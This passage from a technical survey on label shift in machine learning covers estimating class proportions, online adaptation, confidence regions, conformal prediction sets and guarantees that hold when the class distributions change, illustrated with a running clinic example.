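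LEIP's advantage probably also depends on the classifier being accurate, as its designers assume it is. Its last stage counts predicted labels, and that count is biased when classes overlap. In the running example, even a classifier corrected for the true share of 30% flags only 27% of people.

The estimates were less useful for improving the classifiers. Correcting the outputs raised accuracy slightly under strong shift and made no significant difference under milder shift. Under strong shift, it also clearly lowered the average detection rate across classes, which Zhang and colleagues consider the more important measure when many classes are rare. This drop is unsurprising, because the correction reduces overall error by detecting fewer cases of rare classes in exchange for fewer mistakes on common ones. A user who values every class equally needs a different loss function.

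The CIFAR-10 classifier was a ResNet-18 and the MNIST classifier had two layers. Both are small by current standards, and the ranking may differ for large pretrained models, whose probabilities can be wrong in other ways.

### Using similarities between classes

With hundreds of classes, a confusion matrix has thousands of cells, and rare classes provide few examples for estimating them. Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, tries to compensate by sharing information between similar classes. The method links classes in a graph, using similarities computed from text or images, so that "car" is close to "bus" and far from "daisy". Its priors favour similar proportions for linked classes and, in the confusion matrix, similar rates for linked predicted labels. Combining these priors with the data gives a range of plausible proportions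 instead of a single estimate.

Smoothing the confusion matrix seems reasonable, because a photograph of a van is about as likely to be mistaken for a car as for a bus. The prior on the proportions is harder to justify, since classes that look alike need not be equally common. If a road has ten cars for every bus, the prior pulls their estimated proportions together even when nothing has changed since training. Kimura proves that the bias from a wrong graph shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data, so it matters most for small samples, where the method would otherwise be most useful.

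### Adding an expert's bounds to the estimate

The simplest way to use bounds on the proportions is to move any estimate outside them to the nearest permitted value. If the true proportion lies within the bounds, every such move brings the estimate closer to it. In the running example, suppose that the true share is 25%, an expert says it is between 5% and 30%, and the user has 100 unlabelled cases. The bounds then lower the typical error of the estimate from 7.6 to 6.0 percentage points. With 10,000 cases, the typical error is below one percentage point, so the bounds rarely change the estimate.

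A bound is more valuable when the classifier cannot tell two classes apart. Suppose we estimate from unlabelled data that 40% of patients have either a mild or a severe form of a disease, but the classifier labels patients with either form the same way. More unlabelled data will not reveal how many patients have each form. If a doctor knows that severe cases never exceed 5% of patients, then between 35% and 40% have the mild form.

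A false bound makes the estimate wrong however much data the user collects. If the true share is 40% and the upper bound is 30%, the estimate approaches 30%. Correcting the classifier for 30% then adds only about half a percentage point of error, because the curve V is flat in that region. The added error grows as the true share moves further above the bound. With 1,000 cases and the same 40% share, an estimate without the bound would typically be more than three standard errors above 30%, so users should keep that estimate as a check on the bound, even if they act on the bounded one.

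If we express the expert's opinion as a probability distribution, any bias it introduces shrinks towards zero as unlabelled data accumulate. Suppose the expert expects 20% positives, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the true share is 40%. If both the opinion and the sampling error follow normal distributions, the combined estimate is about 35% with 1,000 unlabelled cases and 39% with 10,000.

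### When the proportions keep changing

A single estimate is enough if the class proportions change once and then stay the same. If they keep changing, older cases reflect outdated proportions. Lipton and colleagues point out that using a longer window of past data lowers the sampling error but makes the estimate less current.

Suppose the clinic in the running example sees 100 people a day, and the share of positives, now around 30%, rises by one percentage point a day. Estimating the share from today's cases alone gives a typical error of 8 points. Averaging over five days lowers the error to about 4 points, but a 30-day average lags the true share by 14.5 points. If the share rises by only 0.1 points a day, the best averaging window is about 24 days and the typical error is 2 points. The best window therefore depends on how fast the share changes, which the clinic does not know in advance.

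Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, deal with this problem for classifiers that keep learning. The classifier starts from labelled data, then receives a few unlabelled cases in each round. Without labels it cannot observe its own mistakes, so the method estimates its risk from the linear identity:

estimated risk in round t = Σ_k (estimated share of class k in round t) × (loss on class k in the old labelled data)

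The algorithm estimates the class shares by inverting the confusion matrix. After each round, it adjusts the classifier's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the risk estimated from these shares. Some of the estimated shares may be negative, which can make the estimated risk non-convex and its minimum hard to find. Bai and colleagues keep negative shares because replacing them with zero would bias the estimate. They show that the method still works because the estimate is right on average and the true risk is convex.

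The size of each adjustment plays the same role as the window. With large steps, the classifier follows fast changes but also noise. The ATLAS algorithm avoids choosing a single step size by running several copies of the classifier side by side, each with a step size twice that of the one before. It then averages their parameters, with more weight on copies whose estimated risk has been low so far. It needs only nine copies for 10,000 rounds.

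### What the online guarantee compares against

Earlier work on this problem compared the learner with the best fixed model chosen in hindsight, which is a weak standard when the population keeps changing. If the share of positives in the running example alternates between 10% and 90%, the best fixed rule has a threshold of 1 and an error of 0.159. A rule whose threshold changed with the population would have an error of 0.070.

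Bai and colleagues compare ATLAS with the best model for each round, chosen by someone who knows that round's true population. The sum of the differences in risk is called dynamic regret. Over T rounds, its expected value is at most of order

D^(1/3) T^(2/3)

where D is the total movement of the class proportions, adding up the absolute changes for every class from round to round. (For a nearly constant population, the bound is of order √T.) Dividing by T gives an average regret per round of order (D/T)^(1/3). It approaches zero only if the average movement per round does too, and making the population change eight times more slowly halves the bound. Bai and colleagues show that no algorithm can have a better worst-case rate.

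Dynamic regret measures performance relative to the best model in the same family, such as all logistic regressions on the given inputs. If no model in the family does well, regret can be low while the error is high. The guarantee also covers only the average over many rounds and does not limit the error in any single round. If an attacker can change the class proportions completely every round, D grows in proportion to T and the guarantee no longer gives a useful bound. A minimax classifier would then be safer, because its guarantee does not depend on how fast the proportions change.

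The main experiment on artificial data ran for 10,000 rounds with 100 unlabelled cases in each. The table gives the average error for four patterns of change.

| Method | Gradual change | Alternation between two populations | Smooth cycle | Fast random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed initial model | 7.87% | 7.87% | 7.34% | 7.79% |
| FTH, an earlier online method | 4.70% | 6.50% | 6.36% | 6.60% |
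| Single small step size | 5.35% | 6.17% | 6.37% | 5.46% |
| ATLAS | 5.44% | 4.27% | 5.75% | 4.04% |

ATLAS cut the fixed model's error by almost half when the population changed abruptly or at random, but its protection against fast changes made it less accurate than the earlier method when the population changed slowly. An extended version of ATLAS predicts the next proportions from past patterns or from the current round's unlabelled cases. In the alternating population, three of the four kinds of prediction tested lowered the error further, from 4.27% to between 3.3% and 3.5%. The fourth, averaging over a recent window, raised the error to 4.68% because a window mixes cases from before and after each switch.

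*Online label shift* (2023), by Baby, Garg and colleagues, continued research on changing proportions with a study of dynamic regret. In 2026, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere still listed estimation from a stream of data as future work for methods like theirs.

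## Guarantees from finite data

An estimate that 30% of cases are positive does not bound a classifier's error, because the true share could be higher. A guarantee needs a confidence region, which is a set of class proportions computed from data so that it contains the true target proportions with a stated probability, such as 95%. The user then treats this region as the uncertainty set, as they would an expert's bounds.

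If the region U contains the true target proportions π′, then for every classifier δ

R(π′, δ) ≤ max over π in U of R(π, δ)

The region contains π′ in at least 95% of samples, and whenever it does, the bound on the risk holds for all classifiers at once. The bound therefore holds in at least 95% of samples, even if the user chooses the classifier after seeing the region.

### What 400 unlabelled cases are worth

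Suppose the clinic in the running example applies the training classifier to 400 unlabelled people and it flags 60 of them, or 15%. The usual 95% interval for the flagged share of the whole target population is 11.5% to 18.5%. Putting each end into the inversion formula gives

(0.115 − 0.018) / (0.461 − 0.018) = 0.22 and (0.185 − 0.018) / (0.461 − 0.018) = 0.38

so between 22% and 38% of the target population is positive. This range excludes 50%, where the Bayes risk V peaks, so the data improve the best possible guarantee. The improvement is tiny, however. V is 0.152 at 38%, compared with the 0.159 that the clinic could guarantee with no data at all.

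The table shows what happens with other sample sizes if the classifier always flags 15%. The upper limits are rounded up.

| Unlabelled cases | Upper limit on positives | Best possible guarantee | Guarantee for the training classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.159 | 0.539 |
| 100 | 46% | 0.158 | 0.258 |
| 400 | 38% | 0.152 | 0.216 |
| 1,000 | 35% | 0.148 | 0.200 |
| 10,000 | 32% | 0.143 | 0.185 |

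Unlabelled data help much more if the clinic has to keep its training classifier. The first 100 cases cut that classifier's worst-case error by more than half, because they rule out populations in which most cases are positive.

The region also bounds regret. If between 22% and 38% of people are positive, the minimax-regret rule makes at most 4 more mistakes per 1,000 people than the best classifier for the true share of positives. After 400 cases, the clinic therefore has little to gain from learning the share more precisely, even though its guaranteed error has barely changed.

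These figures assume that the clinic knows the detection rate and the false-alarm rate exactly. Suppose it instead estimated them from 1,000 labelled people in the old population, where the classifier flagged 46 of 100 positives and 16 of 900 negatives. Three quantities are now uncertain, so to be 95% sure that all three intervals are correct, the clinic can allow each a 1.7% chance of being wrong. The detection rate is then between 34% and 58%, and the share of positives is between 14% and 56%.

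The region now includes 50%, so the best guarantee is 0.159, the same as with no target data. With ten times as many labelled people of each class and the same 400 unlabelled cases, the region's upper limit would be 44% and the guarantee would be 0.157.

### A nearly singular confusion matrix

The region is much wider when the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are close. For the classifier trained on 1% positives, these rates are 9.7% and 0.05%. If it flags 12 of 400 people, an exact 95% interval for the flagged share runs from 1.6% to 5.2%. This corresponds to a share of positives between 16% and 53%, even if the clinic knows both rates exactly. With the same number of people, the training classifier gave a range 16 percentage points wide.

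With more classes, the confusion matrix C takes the place of this difference. *From matrix inversion to constraints* gives an upper bound on the width of the region for the importance weights. Let s be a matrix norm of the inverse of C, computed with every cell at its lower limit. The number s tends to infinity as the matrix approaches one with no inverse. The bound has one term that multiplies the uncertainty in the predicted shares by s and another that multiplies the uncertainty in the matrix by s². Uncertainty in the matrix therefore raises the bound more when classes are hard to tell apart.

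The theorem applies only if s times the uncertainty in the matrix is below 1. In the running example, this takes roughly 6,000 labelled cases, and with that many the bound is still far too loose to be useful. The bound explains why regions widen, but finding how wide a region is requires computing the region itself.

### Carrying intervals through the equations

With K classes, the user has K² cells of the confusion matrix and K predicted shares to estimate, and has to turn all these intervals into intervals for the importance weights. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) does this with Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations by hand:

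1. Compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for every cell and every predicted share. These intervals come from the exact binomial distribution, so they are valid for samples of any size. Divide the permitted chance of failure among them.
2. Subtract multiples of the first equation from the others to remove the first unknown, then do the same for the second unknown, and so on. After each subtraction, calculate the lowest and highest value that every coefficient could have.
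3. The last equation now has one unknown, which gives an interval for that class's weight. Substitute this interval into the equation before it, and work back to the first class.

If the original intervals all contain the true values, so do the final ones. The basic version of the algorithm stops with an error if certain coefficients could be zero or negative, which is unlikely when the classifier is reasonably accurate on every class. An extended version relaxes some of these conditions but produces wider intervals.

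Interval arithmetic gives limits that are wider than necessary because it treats each use of the same number as if it could take a different value. In the formula for two classes, the false-alarm rate appears in both the numerator and the denominator. To find the highest possible share of positives, interval arithmetic uses the lowest false-alarm rate in the numerator and the highest in the denominator. In the example with 1,000 labelled people, this raises the upper limit from 56% to 59%. With many classes, elimination uses the same cells repeatedly, so the excess accumulates.

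### Constraints instead of inversion

*From matrix inversion to constraints*, published in September 2026, avoids solving the equations. It starts from the same intervals but asks which weights are compatible with them. For a list of weights w and each predicted label l, it imposes two conditions:

Σ_k (upper limit of C_lk) w_k ≥ lower limit of q_l

Σ_k (lower limit of C_lk) w_k ≤ upper limit of q_l

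Here C_lk is the share of all training cases that belong to class k and receive label l, and q_l is the share of target cases that receive label l. The weights must also be non-negative.

Any weights that solve the equations for some permitted matrix satisfy these conditions, and the converse also holds. As the cells in one row move between their limits, the row's sum takes every value between its lowest and highest. If this range overlaps the interval for q_l, some choice of cells makes the equation true. Rows share no cells, so the user can choose the cells for each row separately. The conditions therefore describe exactly the weights that the intervals allow, and no smaller region is possible without further information.

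The cells of the matrix sum to 1, as do the predicted shares. Also using these facts could shrink the region, but they link the rows, so the region may no longer have straight edges or even be convex.

Because the region has straight edges, the user can find the lowest and highest weight for one class by solving two linear programmes. The paper proves that the resulting intervals are never wider than those from elimination. In its tests on simulated data, the difference grew with the number of classes, and with 200 or more classes the intervals from elimination were typically about 1,900 times as long. With 500 classes, the linear programmes took 1.7 seconds and elimination took 0.3 seconds.

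Separate intervals for each weight still lose information about which weights can occur together. Suppose a classifier can't tell disease A from disease B, and unlabelled data show that together they affect 40% of patients. Each disease could have any share up to 40%, but the two shares must add up to 40%. Separate intervals drop that constraint, so they allow both shares to be 40%. On a dataset of news articles with text and images, the weights that met the joint constraints filled only a small fraction of the box formed by the separate intervals.

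To audit a fixed classifier, the user can work with the joint region directly. The classifier's risk is Σ_k w_k p_k R_k, where p_k is the training proportion of class k. This is linear in the weights w_k, so one more linear programme gives the worst-case risk over the region. The paper mentions choosing a single label by a minimax rule over the region but leaves this to future work, and it warns that its guarantee for sets of labels would not carry over. The argument at the start of this section would still give a bound on the risk.

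### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a list of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A doctor might get "pneumonia or bronchitis" instead of a single diagnosis. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) adapts conformal prediction, a standard way of building such sets, to new class proportions.

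Ordinary conformal prediction needs labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. Each case gets a score for how poorly its true label fits the classifier's prediction, such as one minus the predicted probability of that label. The threshold is the 90th percentile of these scores, with a small adjustment for the sample size. The prediction set for a new case includes every label whose score does not exceed the threshold. The set contains the true label with probability at least 90% however poor the classifier is, although a poor classifier produces large sets.

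This guarantee assumes that new cases come from the old population. In the running example, the training classifier is right for 93% of people when 10% are positive, so prediction sets containing only its predicted label already have more than 90% coverage. If 30% are positive, coverage falls to 83%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas restore the coverage by weighting each labelled case in proportion to the importance weight of its class, so that the weighted scores resemble scores from the target population. The new case also needs a weight, but its class is unknown, so the method computes a separate threshold for each label the prediction set might include.

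With the true importance weights, the coverage guarantee holds exactly for any sample size. With estimated weights, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove it only in the limit of infinite data. They tested the method on wine-quality data in which one class's share rose from 10% to 40% and another's fell from 50% to 10%. Prediction sets with estimated weights had slightly less coverage than intended but did much better than unweighted sets.

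To close this gap, the user computes the threshold for every list of weights in a confidence region and takes the highest. If the region excludes the true weights with probability at most δ and the conformal step fails with probability at most α, then the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α − δ.

Someone who knows nothing about the target proportions can instead require 90% coverage within each class. Podkopaev and Ramdas discuss this option, which needs no weights because label shift leaves the coverage within each class unchanged. The requirement is the counterpart of limiting the largest class-conditional risk. The table compares the three approaches in the running example, where a person whose label is uncertain receives both labels. It assumes that the two bell curves are known and that 30% of people are in fact positive.

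| What the user knows about the share of positives | Readings that get both labels | People who get both labels |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 30% | 1.21 to 1.64 | 9% |
| It is between 22% and 38% | 0.98 to 1.50 | 11% |
| Nothing | 0.72 to 1.28 | 14% |

Knowing nothing about the class proportions adds only 5 people in 100 here to those who get an indecisive answer. With two classes, however, an indecisive answer gives no information. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore suggest that calibrated probabilities may serve users better in that case, and that prediction sets become more attractive as the number of classes grows.

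The 2021 guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. A clinic has only one sample, and if that sample is unrepresentative, the clinic's prediction sets may have less than 90% coverage for as long as it uses them. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* gives a stronger "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that, with high probability over the samples, the sets reach the intended coverage on the target population.

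The paper's experiments used five datasets, including chest X-rays and survey data on heart disease. Sets that allowed for uncertainty in the weights met the PAC guarantee. On the heart data, the guarantee failed for sets that ignored the shift and for sets that corrected for it but treated the estimated weights as exact. The only other method with a guarantee used a cruder upper bound and produced larger sets. The difference in size was large when one CIFAR-10 class grew from 10% to 40%, but small when it grew only to 18%, because the intervals were wide compared with that shift.

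*From matrix inversion to constraints* compared its regions with elimination on four datasets, with 1,000 repetitions for each of 56 combinations of sample size and shift. Point estimates lost coverage under extreme shifts. All the regions kept it above 90%, and the joint region gave the smallest sets of any region. For the joint region, however, the researchers took the highest threshold from 1,000 sampled points, which may miss the true maximum, so the theorem does not guarantee the coverage they observed.

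Another test used a real shift instead of a simulated one, from street scenes in Singapore to street scenes in Boston. Even the true importance weights gave less than 90% coverage there, so label shift probably did not hold. The confidence regions still gave more than 90% coverage, because their extra width partly compensated for the violation. That protection was accidental, and more data would make the regions narrower, so coverage could get worse as a user collects more data while the assumption is false.

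### Testing a correction as labels arrive

Sometimes a clinic already has a proposed correction, perhaps from a survey, and gets a few labelled target cases each day. It can then use the running product described earlier, which supports the correction once it exceeds 20. The clinic can check the product after every case and stop at any time, and the chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%.

Choi (2026) shows in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* how to predict how many cases this takes. If the corrected probabilities are right, the logarithm of the product grows by γ per case on average, where γ is the average KL divergence between the corrected and original class probabilities. The test therefore needs about ln(20)/γ cases. For the correction from 10% to 30% positives in the running example, γ is 0.083, so about 36 labelled people should be enough.

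The same product can also provide evidence against a correction. In a later paper that extends the test to other kinds of correction, Choi notes that the product's reciprocal tests the corrected probabilities. If those probabilities are right, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 1/20. If the share of positives has stayed at 10%, the product should fall to 1/20 after about 50 people.

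A successful test does not show that the correction has the right size. Like risk, the expected growth of the logarithm is linear in the class proportions. In the running example, it is negative at 10% positives, zero at about 18% and positive at 30%. If the true share is 25%, the test will therefore eventually confirm a correction for 30%. Choi recommends that users who want to know the size of the shift estimate it from unlabelled data.

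The 5% limit on false alarms also depends on calibration. The test compares the corrected probabilities with the old ones, so if the old probabilities of a positive were already too low, a correction towards more positives will predict better even when nothing has shifted. Choi measured this effect in simulations of regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. The false-alarm rate was 3.2% with a calibrated model, 36% when the true variance was twice what the model assumed, and 91% when it was four times what the model assumed. The figures for classifiers will differ, but a clinic should check calibration on old data before it starts the test.

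Continuous checking reduced the detection rate only slightly in these simulations. After 50 observations, the test had detected a shift of one standard deviation in 96% of trials, compared with 99% for a test designed for exactly 50 observations. If the clinic estimates the correction from target cases, it must run the test on different target cases.

### No errors in thirty examples

Besides a confidence region for the class proportions, a guarantee must account for sampling error in the class-conditional risks, which are also estimated from finite data. For a rare class, the sample may be very small.

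Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 30 test examples of a rare class. If its true error rate on this class is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^30. This is 5% when r is 0.095, so an error rate of nearly 10% is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence. Ruling out an error rate above 1% at the same confidence level would take 299 examples without an error.

This uncertainty also affects the worst-case bound. Suppose the classifier also has two large classes, and thousands of test examples put its error rate on each of them at 0.02. The rare class has the lowest measured error rate, so the measured worst case over all class proportions is 0.02. If the upper limit of 0.095 is used for the rare class instead, that class determines the worst case, and the guarantee is 0.095. If the rare class can't exceed 20% of the target population, the guarantee is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.095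 = 0.035, still well above the measured 0.02. An audit that uses only measured rates can therefore misidentify the class with the highest risk and understate the worst-case risk.

The upper confidence limit on each class's error rate rises with the number of classes, because all the limits must hold at once. If a classifier makes no errors on 30 examples of a class, the 95% limit for that class is 9.5%. With ten such classes, each limit needs 99.5% confidence to keep 95% confidence overall, which raises it to 16%.

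A single bound can account for both sources of uncertainty. In the earlier clinic example, with 1,000 labelled people and 400 unlabelled ones, the three intervals limit both the error rates and the share of positives, and all hold simultaneously with 95% probability. The training classifier's highest error compatible with these intervals is 0.37, compared with 0.216 when the measured rates were treated as exact.

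An interval for an error rate is valid only if the user fixed the classifier before looking at the test cases, whereas a region for the class proportions is valid for every classifier at once. If the clinic moves the threshold until the two measured error rates match, the true rates will usually differ, and the larger one will exceed the measured value. The clinic can keep the intervals valid by tuning the threshold on one set of labelled cases and measuring the error rates on another, but splitting 30 positives leaves very few for either task.

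### Why more majority examples may not help

Few examples of a class also limit how good a classifier can be, even for a user who knows the target proportions exactly. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* proves a lower bound for two classes that are equally common in the target population. Let n_min be the number of training examples of the smaller class. For every learning algorithm there is a problem on which its expected error exceeds the Bayes risk by at least

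(1/600) · n_min^(−1/3)

The number of majority examples does not appear in the bound. Even if the learner had unlimited majority examples and knew that class's distribution perfectly, it would still need minority examples to judge whether the minority class is more likely to produce a given input.

The proof considers a single feature between 0 and 1 and assumes only that the density of each class has a slope of at most 1. The paper also shows that a simple method attains the same rate. The method discards examples from the majority class until the classes are equal in size, divides the range of the feature into roughly n_min^(1/3) bins, and labels each bin by majority vote.

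The lower bound's rate is more informative than its constant. With 30 minority examples, the bound is only 0.0005, which hardly matters in practice, but a rate of n_min^(−1/3) means that halving the excess error takes eight times as many minority examples. A learner who knows more about the classes can do better. In the running example, if the learner knows that both classes are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, only their means have to be estimated. The excess error then falls in proportion to 1/n_min, so eight times as many minority examples cut it to an eighth. Even then, more majority examples can't make up for a shortage of minority examples.

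An experiment with neural networks agreed with the theory. The training set started with 2,500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs, and the test set had equal numbers of each. Adding only dogs to the training set raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Adding only cats raised it little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original ratio of five to one was less than 2 points better than adding the dogs alone.

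By the theorem, discarding majority examples gives the best possible rate in the worst case, up to a constant factor. That factor can matter, so the theorem doesn't imply that developers should discard them. In published results that the paper collects, the best method had an accuracy of 87.8% on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, compared with 84.6% for undersampling. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 59.5% and 53.1%.

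### What target data add

Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem*, work out how the excess error depends on both the number of training cases and the number of target cases. They also consider two classes, but allow any number of features, d. Two other numbers describe the problem's difficulty. The smoothness α, between 0 and 1, is higher when the class densities change more gradually. The margin β is higher when fewer cases lie near the boundary between the classes.

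With n labelled training cases and m unlabelled target cases, the best possible excess error is of order

[ max( n^(−2α/(2α+d)), 1/m ) ]^((1+β)/2)

The first term comes from learning what each class looks like, and the second from estimating the target proportions. Inverting the confusion matrix and reweighting the training data attains this rate, so no other use of the unlabelled cases can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

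If the m target cases have labels, n + m replaces n in the first term and nothing else changes. A labelled target case is therefore exactly as useful as a labelled training case for learning the distribution of features within each class. This is specific to label shift. A clinic with a million labelled training cases would hardly improve its estimates of these distributions by labelling a thousand target cases. The labels would still make its estimate of the class proportions more precise, but only by a constant factor.

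The first term is usually larger. With ten features, α = 1 and β = 1, the excess error falls as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many training cases. The second term is 1/m, which drops below the first once m exceeds n^(1/6). Ignoring constants, for a million training cases this threshold is ten unlabelled cases, compared with 10,000 if there is only one feature. Constants matter a great deal at such small numbers, and real problems may be far easier than the worst one in the class. Still, as the number of features grows, fewer unlabelled target cases are needed before the labelled training data become the main limit on accuracy.

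This rate depends on the total number of training cases, while the previous one depends on the size of the smaller class. The two are consistent because Maity and colleagues assume that each class makes up at least some fixed share of both populations, so the smaller class grows in proportion to the total. With one feature, α = 1 and β = 0, the first term gives n^(−1/3), the same exponent as before. When positives are one case in a thousand, the constant hidden in the rate becomes very large, and the number of positives is the better guide to what the classifier can learn.

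## When the classes themselves change

Every guarantee so far depends on the label shift assumption. If that assumption fails, a correct bound on the class proportions no longer limits the error, and collecting more unlabelled data does not help.

Suppose a new variant of the disease in the running example makes 30% of people positive but is milder, so readings among positives now follow N(1.5,1) instead of N(2,1). Readings among negatives are unchanged.

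The training classifier, with its threshold of 2.10, used to detect 46% of positives and now detects 27%. It flags 9.5% of people. The inversion estimator still uses the old detection rate, so it gives

(0.095 − 0.018) / (0.461 − 0.018) = 0.17

or 17% positives, little more than half the true share. A confidence interval does not prevent this mistake. With 400 unlabelled cases, the usual 95% interval would run from about 11% to 24%, which excludes the truth. With only 100 cases it would just reach 30%.

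The guarantee no longer holds, even though the doctor's bound of 5% to 30% positives is still true. The rule designed for this range has a threshold of 1.42 and a guaranteed error of 0.139. It now misses 47% of positives instead of 28%, so its error at 30% positives is 0.7 × 0.077 + 0.3 × 0.470 = 0.195.

*From matrix inversion to constraints* reports the same effect of sample size in a simulation where the variance within each class rose by 20%. Prediction sets that allowed for uncertainty in the importance weights kept more than 90% coverage in small and moderate samples. As the samples grew, coverage fell towards that of sets based on a single estimate.

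### An allowance for changed classes

The user can repair the guarantee if they can bound how much each class changes. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input.

Let ε_k be an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs of class k. A fixed classifier is wrong about class k on some set of inputs. The probability of that set is the error rate R_k, and it can rise by at most ε_k. Averaging over the classes gives

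new risk ≤ Σ_k π_k R_k + Σ_k π_k ε_k

In the example, the distance between N(2,1) and N(1.5,1) is 0.197, and the distribution of negatives is unchanged. The bound at 30% positives is therefore 0.139 + 0.3 × 0.197 = 0.198, just above the actual error of 0.195. If some mistakes have a higher loss than others, the user multiplies each ε_k by the difference between the highest and lowest loss on that class.

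The greedy audit for bounded proportions still works after the user replaces each error rate R_k with R_k + ε_k, capped at 1. The result cannot be improved without more information about the change, because if the classifier gets any inputs of a class wrong, a share ε_k of that class could move to them from inputs it gets right.

An equal allowance for every class adds the same amount to the worst-case risk of every classifier that uses the reading, so it does not change which of them is best, but unequal allowances can. Suppose the class proportions are unknown and only positives can change, by up to 0.197. The worst-case error is then 0.356 with a threshold of 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.59 reduces it to 0.277, because the classifier makes fewer mistakes on positives, which are the only class that may become harder to classify.

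Total variation can also be far too strict. If a hospital buys an X-ray machine that prints a small mark in the corner of every image, the old and new images never coincide and the distance between their distributions is 1, even if the classifier ignores the mark. The user can instead measure the distance between the classifier's old and new outputs within each class. This distance is never larger than the one between the inputs, and the same bound holds for any rule that uses only those outputs. For a single fixed classifier, a limit on how far each class's error rate could rise is enough.

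### What unlabelled data can reveal

Choosing ε_k requires knowledge from outside the unlabelled data. Lipton and colleagues say that adapting to an unlabelled population is impossible in general without assumptions about how it differs from the old one. The user can see how common each input is, but the unlabelled cases are compatible with any assignment of classes.

Suppose half the positives now have no symptoms, and their readings follow the negatives' N(0,1) curve. If 30% of people are positive, the readings form a mixture of 85% from the old negative curve and 15% from the old positive curve. A pure label shift to 15% positives would produce the same distribution of readings, so no number of unlabelled cases could distinguish the two. The classifier with a threshold of 1.42 would have an error of 0.108 under the label shift, but its error when half the positives have no symptoms is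 0.235.

The data can show that label shift fails when the new readings do not match any mixture of the old classes. Under label shift, the inversion formula gives the same answer at every threshold, apart from sampling error. The table shows its answers in two cases where label shift fails. In the second, the share of positives is still 10%, but a common cold has raised readings among negatives to N(0.5,1).

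| Threshold used for the estimate | Milder positives, true share 30% | Higher readings among negatives, true share 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.30 | 11% | 12% |
| 2.10 | 17% | 18% |
| 1.00 | 23% | 30% |

The estimates disagree in both columns, so label shift does not hold in either. With 1,000 cases of milder disease, the difference between the estimates at 2.10 and 1.00 is almost three times its standard error, if the clinic knows the old error rates exactly. The positives have changed in one column and the negatives in the other, but the estimates rise in much the same way in both, so the clinic can detect that label shift has failed but can't tell which class has changed.

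More generally, the total variation distance from the new readings to the nearest mixture of the old classes is at most Σ_k π_k ε_k, where π_k are the true proportions. Unlabelled data can therefore give a lower limit on the change within the classes, but no upper limit. For the milder disease, the nearest mixture has about 24% positives and is at a distance of 0.045, while the sum is 0.059. For the disease in which half the positives have no symptoms, the distance is zero and the sum is 0.10.

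A test that uses only the share of flagged cases is weaker still. Lipton and colleagues test for a change in the class proportions by comparing the classifier's predictions on old and new data, and prove that this works if label shift holds. If 17% of people have the milder disease, the training classifier flags 6.2% of all people, the same share as in training. The test would find no shift, although the classifier's error has doubled from 0.070 to 0.140.

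When 30% have the milder disease, maximum likelihood gives an estimate of about 21% positives, which is closer to the truth than the 17% from inversion with the training classifier. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for this kind of robustness. Its guarantee for maximum likelihood allows a small part of the target population to come from an arbitrary distribution, and depends on the size of that part but not on which distribution it is.

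The error that such contamination can cause in the estimated proportions also depends on how distinct the classes are. Lecestre measures this by the smallest total variation distance between a mixture of some of the classes and a mixture of the others. If that distance is close to zero, a small contamination can resemble a large change in the class proportions. When half the positives have no symptoms, the new readings exactly match a mixture with the wrong proportions, so maximum likelihood gives the wrong answer of 15% and the fit does not reveal the error.

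### Classes that were not in the training data

A new class can also appear in the target population. Suppose 60% of people are negative, 30% have the old disease, and 10% have a new one whose readings follow N(4,1). Inversion gives 52% positives at the threshold of 2.10 and an impossible 108% at 3.30, so the clinic would notice that its model is wrong. If readings for the new disease followed N(2,1) instead, the clinic would count those patients as cases of the old disease.

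Even a visible new class may be hard to measure. The same readings could occur without a new disease if a quarter of the positives had become severely ill. A new disease could also have a share of 20% instead of 10%, with half of its patients having the same readings as the old positives.

*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) studies the case where a new class appears, assuming that the known classes still produce the same inputs. The share of the new class can then be identifiable if, for example, some inputs come only from known classes and those inputs are enough to tell the known classes apart. The general problem has no unique answer, so earlier methods for detecting new classes relied on heuristics. On image, text and medical data, the paper's methods had target accuracy 10% to 25% higher than those earlier methods.

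The assumption that each known class keeps the same distribution of inputs is essential. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) considers a new class that arrives while the known classes also change, and finds that conditions used under label shift are then no longer enough to identify the new class, because an unusual input could come from either the new class or a known class that has changed.

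A user who can put an upper limit on the share of new classes still has a guarantee on the error. The classifier has no label for a new class, so it gets every such case wrong. If new classes make up at most 5% of people, and at most 30% of the rest are positive, the classifier with threshold 1.42 has an error of at most 0.95 × 0.139 + 0.05 = 0.182.

### Guarantees from class proportions alone

At the other extreme from label shift, a user may know something about the class proportions but nothing about the inputs each class will produce. The error is then highest when every class produces the same inputs, so the input contains no information about the class. This is the useless test from the discussion of the minimax classifier.

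If at most 30% of people are positive, a rule that ignores the readings and always answers "negative" is wrong about at most 30% of them, however the readings change. No rule can guarantee a lower error rate, because if 30% of people are positive and both classes have the same distribution of readings, every rule is wrong at least 30% of the time.

For an uncertainty set U defined by bounds on the proportions, the best guarantee is

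max over π in U of (1 − max_k π_k)

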